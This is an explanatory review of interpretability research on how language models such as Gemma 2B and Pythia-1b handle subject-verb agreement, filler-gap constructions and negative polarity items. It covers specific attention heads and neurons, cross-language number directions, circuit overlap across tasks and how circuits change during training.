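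Many important features represented syntactic structure, but some reflected heuristics unrelated to syntax. Most active features supported one reading while others supported the alternative, so the models seem to give some weight to both at once. This complicates the simple picture of an agreement circuit, in which the model first identifies the subject and then carries its number to the verb. If the structure is still uncertain, the model may have to prepare for more than one possible subject.

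When Hanna and Mueller also asked the models follow-up questions about the sentences, the models did not reuse the features that had determined the continuation. A circuit that predicts the next word correctly may therefore not be used when the same model answers a question about who did what.

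## Two agreement circuits described from subject to verb

In two studies, researchers traced the subject's number to the verb and identified the heads and neurons that handle it. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, worked mainly on Gemma 2B, a Google model with 18 layers, and compared English with Spanish. Yao and colleagues worked on Pythia-1b in English only, but they scored their circuit as a whole and tested it on many kinds of sentence. Both studies cover all three steps of an agreement circuit: registering the number, carrying it and reading it out.

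### Gemma 2B in English

The English sentences have a relative clause between the subject and the verb. "The executive that embarrassed the manager" takes "has", and "The executives that embarrassed the manager" takes "have". Ferrando and Costa-jussà patched activations from the first sentence into a run on the second.

In the early layers, patching the vector at the subject noun strongly affected the predicted verb. In the middle layers, patching at "that" and "embarrassed" also had an effect, so some information about the subject's number had spread to those words by then. This information reached "manager", the last word before the verb, at layer 13. When the researchers patched single heads at that position, head 7 of layer 13 (L13H7, counting from zero) had the largest effect. Head L17H4 also pushed the prediction toward the right verb, while L17H7 pushed it away.

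L17H4 attends mostly to the subject noun, but L13H7 spreads its attention over much of the sentence. Since other words already contain the subject's number by layer 13, L13H7 may collect it from several of them without finding the subject itself. In that case, earlier heads, which Ferrando and Costa-jussà did not trace, must have distinguished "executives" from "manager".

To find the parts that turn the signal into a verb form, they multiplied each part's output by the unembedding and compared the resulting logits of the two verbs. This measures only a part's direct contribution, not its effect through later layers. The MLPs in layers 13 to 16 made most of the direct contribution. The layer 13 MLP contributed the most, and one of its neurons, number 2069, stood out.

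Gemma's MLPs are gated, which means that each neuron's value is a product:

neuron = g(x · w_gate) × (x · w_in)

Here x is the vector from the residual stream, w_gate and w_in are two sets of weights, and g is a nonlinear function. The second factor can have either sign, so the neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. If g outputs 2, a second factor of +1.5 gives an activation of +3, and a second factor of −1.5 gives −3. Neuron 2069 raises the logits of plural forms such as "are" and "were" when its activation is positive, and those of singular forms such as "is" and "has" when its activation is negative.

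Ferrando and Costa-jussà then took the dot product of L13H7's output and the neuron's w_in. It was negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones, so the head pushes neuron 2069 in the right direction. Several influential neurons in layer 16 also distinguished the two. The dot product doesn't measure how much of the neuron's value comes from this head, because x also contains what the other components have written.

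### An English direction that flips Spanish verbs

For the Spanish sentences, Ferrando and Costa-jussà had GPT-4 suggest nouns and verbs and kept those that are a single token in Gemma. "El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante" ("The engineer who helped the singer") needs the singular "era", and "Los ingenieros que ayudaron al cantante" needs the plural "eran". The article and the verb inside the relative clause change along with the noun, so these sentences contain more clues to the subject's number than the English ones.

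Patching identified the same three heads. L13H7 and L17H4 again helped, while L17H7 opposed them. The MLP in layer 13 again had the largest effect, and the MLP in layer 17 contributed more than it did in English. One neuron in the layer 17 MLP responds only to plural subjects and promotes plural verbs in several other languages, such as Italian "avevano" and French "ont".

To find the direction that L13H7 uses for number, the researchers collected its outputs at the last word and applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. In both languages, this direction clearly separated sentences with singular subjects from those with plural ones. They then took the direction from the English sentences, gave it a length of 1, and added it to or subtracted it from the head's output on Spanish sentences:

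new output = old output ± α × (English direction)

Suppose the component of the head's output along the direction is −2 for singular subjects and +2 for plural ones. Adding the direction with α = 5 changes −2 to +3, so the later neurons receive a plural signal. In the experiment, adding the direction flipped the average preference from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting it did the reverse.

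The paper shows the size of these changes only in charts, but it lists the ten most probable next words for one Spanish sentence. Before the vector was added, the list included the singular forms "era", "es" and "fue", with "era" fourth. Afterwards, all three were gone, and the plural forms "son" and "eran" were seventh and tenth. Most of the other words, such as "de" and "en", stayed on the list, so the vector had not simply disrupted the prediction.

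The result is stronger because the researchers found the direction with principal component analysis, which, unlike distributed alignment search (DAS), uses neither the model's verb predictions nor the labels "singular" and "plural". The size of the push is a weaker point. In the conference version, Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the direction from 50 English examples and made the added vector as long as the head's whole output. In the other version, they chose α on a separate set of sentences. A push of that size may go beyond anything the head normally produces, and the paper doesn't compare it with an equally large push in a random direction.

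The larger Gemma 7B and the newer Gemma 2 2B each have a similar head, L22H6 and L19H3 respectively. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction completely flipped the preference from plural to singular Spanish verbs, but in the singular-to-plural case it only weakened the preference for the singular verb.

### Other languages

English and Spanish are fairly similar, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà cautioned that their result might not hold for more distant languages. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues tested this with DAS in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). They learned a direction for number in one language and swapped it in sentences of another, using four models outside the Gemma family. Across languages, the swaps changed the verb significantly more than they changed unrelated words such as "dog" and "run". The swaps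 worked better between languages with similar syntax. The number direction therefore seems to be partly shared across languages, but less so between distant ones than the Spanish result might suggest.

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) compared heads across 29 languages and five families of models in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*. They patched every head while the model completed prompts such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", then correlated the heads' effects between languages. For the contrast between "he" and "they", the average correlation within a model was about 0.55 among languages that mark the difference on the verb. English resembled these languages more in the third person singular, where its verbs take an "-s", than in contexts where its verbs don't change.

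This supports the idea of shared transport heads, but the prompts leave out the hard part of agreement, since the subject is a pronoun right before the verb, with no distractor. The correlation also ignores the sign of each effect, so a head that helps in one language and hinders in another counts as similar in both.

### Eighteen neurons and one head in Pythia-1b

Yao and colleagues built their circuit from phrases such as "The guard near the doctors". Its transport head is also called L13H7, but this is a coincidence because the two models have unrelated weights. Earlier in training, other heads carried most of the signal.

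The circuit has ten neurons at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, and eight at the last word before the verb, in layers 14 and 15. The table gives the average activations of five of them.

| Neuron | Position | Singular subject | Plural subject | Effect on the verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, number 5060 | Subject | −0.11 | 3.55 | Signals a plural |
| Layer 14, number 1160 | Last word | −0.06 | 2.88 | Favours the right verb |
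| Layer 14, number 4146 | Last word | 1.67 | −0.05 | Favours the right verb |
| Layer 15, number 2511 | Last word | −0.05 | 1.36 | Opposes the right verb |
| Layer 15, number 2305 | Last word | 1.46 | −0.10 | Opposes the right verb |

All ten neurons at the subject detect plural nouns. Yao and colleagues measured them on 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns and on 144 other words, such as verbs and adjectives. The neurons were strongly active on plural nouns and close to zero on everything else, so they barely distinguish singular nouns from words that aren't nouns. Six of the ten distinguish plural from singular nouns better than any other neuron in their layer.

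L13H7 carries the signal to the last word, copying most of it directly from the subject and some from the preposition. When the researchers swapped only what the head copies from one position, the preposition had about half the effect of the subject (0.18 against 0.38). Some earlier head must have brought the subject's number to the preposition, but the circuit doesn't include that head.

At the last word, three neurons raise the verb that fits the subject. The strongest plural one raises "are", "were" and "have" and lowers "is", "was" and "has", and the strongest singular one does the reverse. The other five neurons respond to the subject's number just as reliably but raise the wrong verb. Setting all five to their average values increased the model's preference for the right verb by 24.7%, from a logit difference of 3.48 to about 4.34. Yao and colleagues don't explain why the model has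 these five neurons, but kept them in the circuit because they wanted it to represent what the model does, even where that works against the right answer.

### How much of agreement the circuit accounts for

On 192 new pairs with a prepositional phrase, the model's average logit difference was 3.48 in favour of the right verb. Replacing the activations of the 18 neurons and the head with their averages lowered it to 0.76:

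necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

Swapping in their activations from the partner sentence, where the subject has the other number, moved it to −2.29. On the partner sentences themselves, it is −3.48:

sufficiency = (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

In the intact model, the right verb is typically 32 times as likely as the wrong one. After the averaging, it is still about twice as likely, so some information about grammatical number reaches the verb by other routes. After the swap, the wrong verb is about ten times as likely as the right one.

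Yao and colleagues compared these scores with those of the circuit's scope, the larger set of parts they chose it from. The scope consists of L13H7, every MLP neuron in layers 1 to 12 at the subject, and every MLP neuron in layers 14 and 15 at the last word, or about 115,000 neurons. The scope's necessity is 83% and its sufficiency 88%, so the 18 neurons do nearly as well as a set about 6,000 times larger. The researchers also left the circuit unchanged and replaced the scope's other neurons with their values from random sentences. The logit difference was 3.68 when the random sentence's subject had the same number as the original and 3.54 when it didn't. The other neurons therefore carry very little information about number that matters for the verb.

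However, most of the circuit's score comes from the head, L13H7, which alone has a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%. The 18 neurons add 11 and 15 percentage points. The swap also replaces the head's output directly, including what it copied from the preposition, so the circuit's 83% sufficiency doesn't mean that the ten neurons at the subject supply everything the head carries.

Yao and colleagues used DAS to find a single direction in the head's 256-dimensional output before the final projection. This direction accounts for almost all of the head's contribution.

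| Part of L13H7 | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head | 67% | 68% |
| One direction | 70.9% | 71.5% |
| The other 255 dimensions | −4.5% | −3.3% |

The direction has a slightly larger effect than the whole head because the remaining dimensions have a small negative effect on agreement. The scores of the two parts sum to 66.4% and 68.2%, very close to those of the whole head.

Swapping a learned direction can give misleading results. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed this on the task with Mary and John, where swapping a direction in one MLP produced a signal that the MLP doesn't write on the task's ordinary sentences. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes the wider argument. In Pythia-1b, swapping the head's whole output has nearly the same effect as swapping the learned direction. This is reassuring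 because the whole-head swap uses only outputs that the head produces on real sentences.

### New sentences, and one that breaks the circuit

Yao and colleagues found the circuit using only prepositional phrases, 16 subject nouns and six verb forms, then tested it on other material. A dash means they reported only sufficiency.

| Test | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
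| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| No distractor | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia sentences | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |
| New subjects | The lawyer near the doctors | – | 82% |
| New verbs | The guard near the doctors (runs / run) | – | 85% |
| Opening phrase | At the office, the guard near the doctors | – | 85% |
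| Longer distractor | The guard near the respected senior doctors | – | 88% |
| Added adverb | The guard near the doctors often | – | 42% |

The scores for relative clauses are good evidence that the circuit isn't specific to prepositional phrases. The 80 sentences in the Wikipedia test vary in vocabulary and in the distance between subject and verb, but the subject is always the second word, right after "The". A model that always used the first noun would therefore get them all right.

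The opening phrases are more useful for ruling out that shortcut. In "At the office, the guards near the doctor", the first noun is "office", yet the model still gives a plural verb a higher probability than a singular one, and swapping the circuit's activations at "guards" still reverses this. But "office" comes after a preposition, so the model might be using the first noun that doesn't follow one. Yao and colleagues did not test sentences such as "The guard's keys are", where that rule also fails.

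The swap fails most clearly when an adverb comes before the verb. In "The guard near the doctors often", it lowered the logit difference from 3.70 to 0.56, so on average the model still preferred the original verb. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons at the last word work only when that word ends a noun phrase. After "often", the model may use other neurons to choose the verb, or another head to carry the number. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because it swaps the head and the neurons together.

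### What the researchers concede

Yao and colleagues chose some of the neurons by hand. They started with neurons that scored highly under relevance patching (RelP) and added a few identified in an earlier analysis because they write along the model's number direction. They then removed the three least important of these 21 candidates, leaving 18. They don't claim to have found the smallest or best possible circuit. The hand-picking probably did little harm, since all 18 neurons also rank among the top 35 under two versions of RelP and a separate gradient method. But another team following the same steps might not get the same 18.

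The circuit leaves out the first MLP, which is a more serious gap. When the researchers replaced that MLP's output at the subject with an average, the model's loss on the correct verb rose by 0.82, equivalent to a typical drop of 56% in the verb's probability. Doing the same to the layer 5 MLP had almost no effect. They suggest that the first MLP may construct the number feature and the circuit only transports it. If so, the circuit begins after the model has represented "guards" as plural. This measurement doesn't establish that, because the probability of "are" can also fall if the model becomes less likely to predict any verb.

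The circuit also omits a second transport head, L15H2, for which the lower of the necessity and sufficiency scores is about 14%. Yao and colleagues therefore present the circuit as one route through L13H7, not as the complete mechanism for agreement in Pythia-1b.

### Similarities and differences between the two circuits

In both models, one late attention head does the most to carry the subject's number to the last word, and it writes the number along one direction. A few neurons in the following MLPs respond to that direction and make whole sets of verb forms more likely. Both models also pass part of the information through words between the subject and the verb, and both have components that make the correct verb form less likely. The models come from different developers, and the researchers used different sentences and partly different methods, so the resemblance is unlikely to be an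 artefact of one experimental setup.

The neurons that read the signal differ between the two models, probably because the models are built differently. Gemma's gated neurons can be strongly negative, so neuron 2069 can promote plural verbs when it has one sign and singular verbs when it has the other. Pythia's neurons can't fall far below zero, and it has separate ones for singular and plural subjects. When Gemma's neuron 2069 is negative, it promotes mostly singular verbs, but also a few plural ones from other languages, such as Italian "sembrano".

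The evidence for the two circuits also differs. Ferrando and Costa-jussà showed that the direction works in a second language and that related models have a similar head. They did not identify neurons at the subject or test the head and neurons together, so Gemma has no figure comparable to Pythia's 78% and 83%.

Neither circuit explains how the model distinguishes the subject from the distractor. Ferrando and Costa-jussà did not trace the heads that spread the subject's number to other words. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the two sentences of a pair always have the same distractor, so a swap never changes the distractor's number. The swap can show that L13H7 carries the number of "guard", but not why the head doesn't carry the number of "doctors" instead. The circuit also doesn't explain Pythia-1b's remaining errors, which all involve a distractor whose number differs from the subject's.

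## Comparisons across constructions, tasks and training stages

Pythia-1b's agreement circuit works across prepositional phrases and relative clauses, and Marks and colleagues found that Pythia-70M uses largely the same features for both structures. But all of these sentences involve the same dependency, between a verb and an earlier noun. A model might use some of the same parts for other grammatical dependencies, or it might have a separate circuit for each construction.

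### One direction for seven filler-gap constructions

Linguists largely agree that filler-gap constructions have much in common, even when the sentences look different. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tests whether language models treat them alike, using minimal pairs written for seven constructions. In each pair, one sentence beginning has a filler that serves as the verb's object, so the sentence can end or continue. The other has no filler, so the verb still needs an object. The last column shows how often each construction occurs in 16,622 English sentences from the web.

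| Construction | With a filler (next word) | Without (next word) | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked (.) | I know that the man liked (him) | 308, with the next row |
| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked (.) | I wonder if the man liked (him) | |
| Direct question | Who did the man like (?) | Did the man like (him) | 82 |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked (was) | The boy and the man liked (him) | 504 |
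| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked (.) | It was clear that the man liked (the boy) | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked (was) | That the man liked (it) | 6 |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked (.) | Actually, the man liked (the boy) | 6 |

Boguraev and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction to swap between two sentences. Suppose they learn the direction from questions and then swap it into "It was clear that the man liked". If the model then predicts a full stop instead of an object, it must represent the missing object similarly in questions and clefts. In the main experiment, they learned a direction from six constructions and tested it on the seventh, using Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

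They also tested the directions on two controls. One was subject-verb agreement, which spans a similar distance but has no gap. The other compared verbs that take an object with verbs that don't, so the choice was again between a full stop and "him", but there was no filler. In the single-clause sentences, the directions worked significantly better on the held-out constructions than on either control, at every position tested. Without the second control, a direction that merely made full stops more likely would have looked like a shared mechanism.

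The transfer depended partly on whether the words stood for a person ("who") or a thing ("what"), a difference that is not supposed to affect sentence structure. In the smallest model, swapping the direction at the verb changed the logit difference by about 11.2 when the training and test sentences matched in this respect and by about 6.9 when they didn't. Whether the training examples included the construction itself made no significant difference at that position.

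Boguraev and colleagues then learned directions from one construction at a time. Directions from frequent constructions tended to work well on others, and directions learned elsewhere tended to work well on rare constructions. The researchers suggest that training data contains too few pseudo-clefts for a model to develop a separate mechanism for them, so it uses the one for questions. Relative clauses and topicalization are exceptions to the pattern. Relative clauses are the most frequent construction, but their directions transferred poorly, and topicalization is rare, but directions from elsewhere had little effect on it. The researchers attribute both exceptions to grammatical differences from the other constructions, which is plausible but hard to test with only seven constructions. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes the result as evidence for a shared representation to which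 the constructions contribute unequally.

The transfer was also weak across clauses. In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", a direction learned from one-clause sentences worked as far as "nurse", where nothing yet shows that a second clause is coming. Its effect dropped at "said" and recovered by "liked", so the model doesn't seem to keep the same signal active all the way from the filler to the gap.

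### Three shared heads in Pythia 1B

These swaps changed vectors in the residual stream, so they don't show which parts of the model wrote those vectors. One set of heads could carry the filler in questions and another set in clefts, with both writing along the same direction. Kumon and Yanaka therefore applied activation patching to each attention head and MLP of Pythia 1B, using the same seven constructions. They used a much larger vocabulary and several different words as possible continuations.

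Their control task does not test grammar. The model should predict "France" after "Paris is the capital of" and "Italy" after "Rome is the capital of". As in the grammar task, the model has to move information from an early word to the last position, over a similar distance.

Heads 5 and 6 of layer 7 and head 2 of layer 9 (7.5, 7.6 and 9.2) had large effects at the verb in all seven filler-gap constructions. Early-layer MLPs first process the filler at its own position. The three heads then bring the information to the verb, and later MLPs turn it into a prediction. The capitals task showed a different pattern, so these heads don't simply carry whatever early information the model needs.

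The three heads also stood out in 20 naturally occurring sentences with embedded questions. Pythia 2.8B, Pythia 6.9B and two Gemma 3 models each had their own shared mechanism, which began in earlier layers than the one in Pythia 1B.

Kumon and Yanaka compared each construction's pattern of scores across the model but did not calculate how similar any two patterns were. The test sentences may also make the constructions look more alike than they are, because all seven templates end in an article, a noun and a verb whose object is the missing word.

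In this model, mostly different heads carry information about fillers and about subject number. The main head for agreement is L13H7, four layers after the last of the three filler-gap heads. Yao and colleagues do rank head 7.6 third for agreement, but the lower of its necessity and sufficiency scores is only 6.4%, about a tenth of the equivalent figure for L13H7.

### No common mechanism for negative polarity

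Negative polarity items such as "any" and "ever" can follow many kinds of expression. Kumon and Yanaka tested eight, including negation ("No student has liked any"), conditionals ("The host will sleep if the guest eats any"), simple questions ("Has the actor sold any") and superlatives ("This is the fastest kid that had liked any").

An early theory in linguistics held that, in all such cases, these words need a context in which a general statement implies a more specific one. "No student owns a car" implies "No student owns a red car", so "any" can follow "no student". In 2021, Jumelet and colleagues argued that a small LSTM language model follows a rule of this kind. If transformers did too, the same heads might be important in all eight constructions.

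Because "any" has no natural counterpart, Kumon and Yanaka compared the probability of the same word in two sentences:

score = log [ *p*(any after "No…") / *p*(any after "The…") × *p*(any after "The…", patched from "No…") / *p*(any after "No…", patched from "The…") ]

Suppose "any" has a probability of 4% after "No student has liked" and 0.1% after "The student has liked". A patch that leaves these values unchanged has a score of log(40 × 1/40) = 0. A patch that swaps them has a score of log(40 × 40), or about 7.4.

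The pattern of scores varied between constructions. With "no", some of the attention outputs that mattered were in earlier layers, so the information reached the last word sooner. In conditionals and superlatives, different attention blocks and MLPs had the largest effects at the last word. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the model has to combine sentence structure with the meaning of words such as "if" and "fastest", and that this combination varies between constructions.

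The information could still be concentrated within each construction, with a model using several compact mechanisms instead of one general one. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts had found that swapping a single direction was nearly as effective as swapping the whole vector in one of their negative polarity tasks. The eight templates also differ more from each other than the filler-gap templates do, which could account for some of the variation.

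### Amplifying the filler-gap heads

If the three heads help with filler-gap dependencies, strengthening them should improve the model's grammar. Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' outputs by a factor between 0.8 and 1.5 and tested Pythia 1B on sentence pairs from BLiMP. They used only pairs with the same number of tokens in both sentences, because a difference in length can distort the comparison of probabilities.

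Amplification improved accuracy on some filler-gap sentences and left it unchanged on others, mostly those where accuracy was already near the maximum. Accuracy also improved on sentences where the gap was the subject or a preposition's object, although the search had used only gaps in the verb's object position. This is better evidence of a general filler-gap mechanism than the patching results alone.

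Accuracy also rose in other categories, including islands, negative polarity items and sentences with one clause inside another. In subject-verb agreement, all the improvement came from sentences with a distractor in a prepositional phrase or relative clause. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may track hierarchical structure more generally. Tracking this structure could help an agreement circuit find the right subject, even though another head carries the subject's number. However, they did not report what happens when other heads in the same layers are amplified, so the wider gains may not be specific to these three heads.

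In an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B, amplifying the corresponding heads raised accuracy on HANS from 52.3% to 54.9%. HANS tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another without relying on the words they share. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model still did poorly.

### What DAS learns from familiar words

Kumon and Yanaka repeated their filler-gap experiments with DAS to see whether it would identify the same parts. They learned directions from 200 sentence pairs per construction and tested them on two sets of new sentences, one with the training vocabulary and one with entirely different words and a different template. The directions did not generalize to the second set. Activation patching, which involves no training, gave consistent results on both sets.

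DAS was also misleading about where the mechanism is. When applied to the attention output of whole layers, it scored lower than patching in the early and middle layers, even with familiar words. A researcher who used only DAS might therefore attribute too much of the mechanism to later layers. Learning a separate direction for each head brought the results closer to those from patching.

These problems weaken some of the evidence from Boguraev and colleagues, whose training and test sentences had similar vocabulary. The effect of matching people with people and things with things could partly reflect the words that DAS learned from, since switching from people to things also replaces "who" with "what" and "him" with "it". The main conclusion has stronger support. Their second control showed much less transfer even though it used the same continuations as the filler-gap sentences, and patching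 found shared heads without learning anything from the sentences.

### Ten tasks in five models

In 2025, Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for a wider range of tasks to find out whether language models separate language from other kinds of thinking, as some neuroscientists believe the human brain does. They chose five "formal" tasks, which concern the form of language, and five "functional" tasks, which involve reasoning, facts or keeping track of a situation.

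| Formal tasks | Functional tasks |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | Completing a sentence with "Mary" or "John" |
| Gendered pronouns ("Maria said that she") | Remembering which object is in which box |
| Negative polarity items | Remembering the colour of an object |
| Plurals of invented words ("one trult, two trults") | Naming a later year |
| Categories ("Roses are a type of flower") | Naming a country's capital |

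The formal group is broader than grammar, since the last task in it depends on the meanings of words.

The five models had between 2 and 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. For each task and model, Hanna and colleagues ranked the edges with EAP-IG and took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. The agreement circuit had 0.71% of the edges on average, while the circuit for the colours of objects had 3.00%.

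They first measured the edges two circuits share as a fraction of all the edges in either circuit. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 26, the overlap is 26/174, or about 0.15. They then measured cross-task faithfulness by running one task's circuit on another task.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
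| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

By the first measure, formal tasks have little more in common with each other than with functional tasks. Nearly all the overlaps were larger than the 0.005 or so expected by chance for two random circuits that each contain 1% of the edges. But they were far below the 0.43 overlap for two nearly identical tasks, naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital.

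Much of the overlap had little to do with language. Every circuit included all of the model's MLPs, and most edges common to all the circuits connected MLPs to each other. Hanna and colleagues call this an "MLP backbone". Removing it from the comparison at least halved the size of the circuits, although the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

Cross-task faithfulness separates the two groups more clearly. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits performed them best, all five formal tasks formed one cluster. The separation was stronger when they built the circuits from whole heads and MLPs or from single entries in their outputs. Among the circuits built from whole heads and MLPs, those for agreement and negative polarity items did relatively well on each other's tasks and on the pronoun and invented-plural tasks.

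Still, a median of 0.11 means that one formal circuit typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task. The formal circuits are somewhat similar, but they are far from being a single circuit for grammar.

### Why overlap and performance disagree

Overlap counts every edge equally, but a circuit's performance depends on what its edges do. Suppose circuits A and B, found for tasks A and B, have 100 edges each and share only 10, an overlap of 10/190, or 0.05. If those 10 edges account for most of circuit B's performance on task B, circuit A may also perform much of task B. Now suppose the circuits share 90 edges, an overlap of 90/110, or 0.82. If one of the 10 edges that A lacks is circuit B's only route for carrying information to the last word, A will fail at task B.

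Differences in size also limit the overlap. Even if the average agreement circuit lay entirely inside the circuit for colours, their overlap could be at most 0.71/3.00, or 0.24. Cross-task faithfulness has no such limit, although larger circuits have some advantage.

Hanna and colleagues consider cross-task faithfulness a valid measure of similarity because it takes the importance of each edge into account. But a circuit can score well on another task by leaving out parts that the model uses but that work against the right answer. An overlap measure that weighted each edge by its effect might be better than either cross-task faithfulness or unweighted overlap. The researchers could not rely on one because EAP-IG is better at ranking edges than at estimating the size of their effects.

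The two measures therefore measure different things. For someone who wants to edit a model's agreement circuit without affecting how it handles pronouns, whether the important edges are shared matters more than how many are shared. The study used only one kind of sentence for most tasks, so it can't show whether different agreement constructions share a circuit.

### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

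All these comparisons use fully trained models. Following a model through training can show whether a part develops together with the ability it is supposed to explain.

An early study of this kind, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), followed up on Clark and colleagues' finding that some of BERT's attention heads attend to grammatically linked words. The researchers trained the base version of BERT from scratch three times and measured how well its attention weights matched the grammatical links between words. The match improved abruptly during training, and accuracy on BLiMP began to rise quickly soon afterwards.

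The order of events suggests that grammatical ability depends on these heads but doesn't prove it. Chen and colleagues therefore interfered with the training itself. They added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

new loss = usual loss + λ × (sum of the attention weights between linked words)

For each link, they used the largest weight in any head. A positive λ discourages attention between linked words, and a negative λ encourages it. The table shows the results after 100,000 training steps.

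| Training | Loss | Accuracy on BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% |
| Syntactic attention suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Syntactic attention encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability to develop, but their figures support a weaker claim. Guessing would give 50% on BLiMP, so the model with suppressed syntactic attention kept about 70% of the normal model's advantage over guessing. The penalty used to suppress syntactic attention may also have blocked useful non-syntactic attention, since grammatically linked words are often neighbours. Encouraging syntactic attention did not improve the model's grammar and made its predictions much worse overall.

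Briefly suppressing syntactic attention slightly improved the model, although the benefit faded with longer training. The researchers think that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which the model can learn earlier when syntactic attention is suppressed. If the suppression lasted too long, the abrupt rise in syntactic attention never occurred. The worst time to end the suppression was while the model was learning the other strategy.

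This experiment suppressed a head during training to test whether BERT could learn to do without it, and BERT partly could. Ablating a head in a finished model can't test this, because it shows only whether the model needs the head now.

### Changing heads in larger models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues extended this approach to models that predict the next word. They searched for circuits throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using four tasks, including subject-verb agreement. Models of different sizes generally learned each task after training on a similar amount of text.

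The heads that did a particular job often changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped after about 30 billion. The model's performance remained stable because other heads took over. The researchers concluded that the circuit's algorithm stays the same while the heads that carry it out change.

They tested that conclusion only on the task with Mary and John, where earlier work had already described the algorithm. For agreement, they reported the size of the circuit, which generally increased with model size (a correlation of 0.72) and sometimes fluctuated during training. They regarded agreement as mainly a task for MLPs and did not follow the heads that carry the subject's number.

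The frequency of a construction may affect how early in training its circuit stabilizes. Kumon and Yanaka repeated their patching experiments on six Pythia 1B checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training). The effects in the residual stream had nearly reached their final values by step 4,000 of 143,000 for embedded questions, but were still below them at step 10,000 for pseudo-clefts. In both cases, the effects developed first in the earlier layers.

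Embedded questions outnumbered pseudo-clefts 308 to 6 in the collection that Boguraev and colleagues used. Frequency is a reasonable explanation, since the other filler-gap constructions showed the same general trend. It is not established, because those sentences were not Pythia's training data and the two constructions also differ in other ways.

### How the agreement circuit changes during training

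Yao and colleagues followed agreement much more closely, down to single neurons. They studied Pythia-1b and ten versions of Pythia-410m trained with different random seeds. At steps 256 and 512, the models always preferred singular verbs, so they got less than 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000, after less than 2% of training and about 4 billion tokens, Pythia-1b's accuracy was 99.0% and the median for the smaller models was 96.9%.

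Accuracy later fell slightly, to 94.8% in Pythia-1b and a median of 91.7% in the smaller models. Yao and colleagues call the drop "somewhat mysterious". The average logit difference stayed about the same or rose a little, so the models had not become less confident overall.

Meanwhile, the circuit kept changing. To measure its size, the researchers ranked the MLP neurons at the subject by relevance patching (RelP). They then tested groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 neurons and so on to estimate how many of the top neurons were needed for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50%. For the attention heads, the table gives the lower of each head's necessity and sufficiency at the last word. A dash means the number wasn't reported or the head wasn't among the top five.

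| Training step | Neurons needed at the subject | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | – | 42.5% | 48.4% | – |
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | – |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The number of neurons fell sharply between steps 2,000 and 18,000 and then levelled off, with some fluctuation. Most neurons in the later sets had also been in the earlier ones. All 21 neurons at step 18,000 had been among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still among the 31 at the end of training.

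As in earlier work on neuron circuits, a poor ranking of neurons could make the early circuit look larger than it was, so Yao and colleagues also calculated the scores a second way. They measured how much the 16 top-ranked neurons add to the effect of the heads, as a share of what 1,024 neurons add. With either method, the share was between 11% and 18% at step 2,000 and between 52% and 66% at the end of training. The concentration in fewer neurons therefore seems to be a real change in the model, at least by these two related methods.

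At the start of the same period, two heads in the last layer, L15H7 and L15H2, carried nearly all of the signal, but L13H7 had overtaken both by step 18,000. To find out which neurons worked with which head, the researchers changed a neuron at the subject while preventing one head from reading the change. Any part of the neuron's effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Many of the same neurons stayed important throughout, but the head that carried their signal changed from L15H7 to L13H7.

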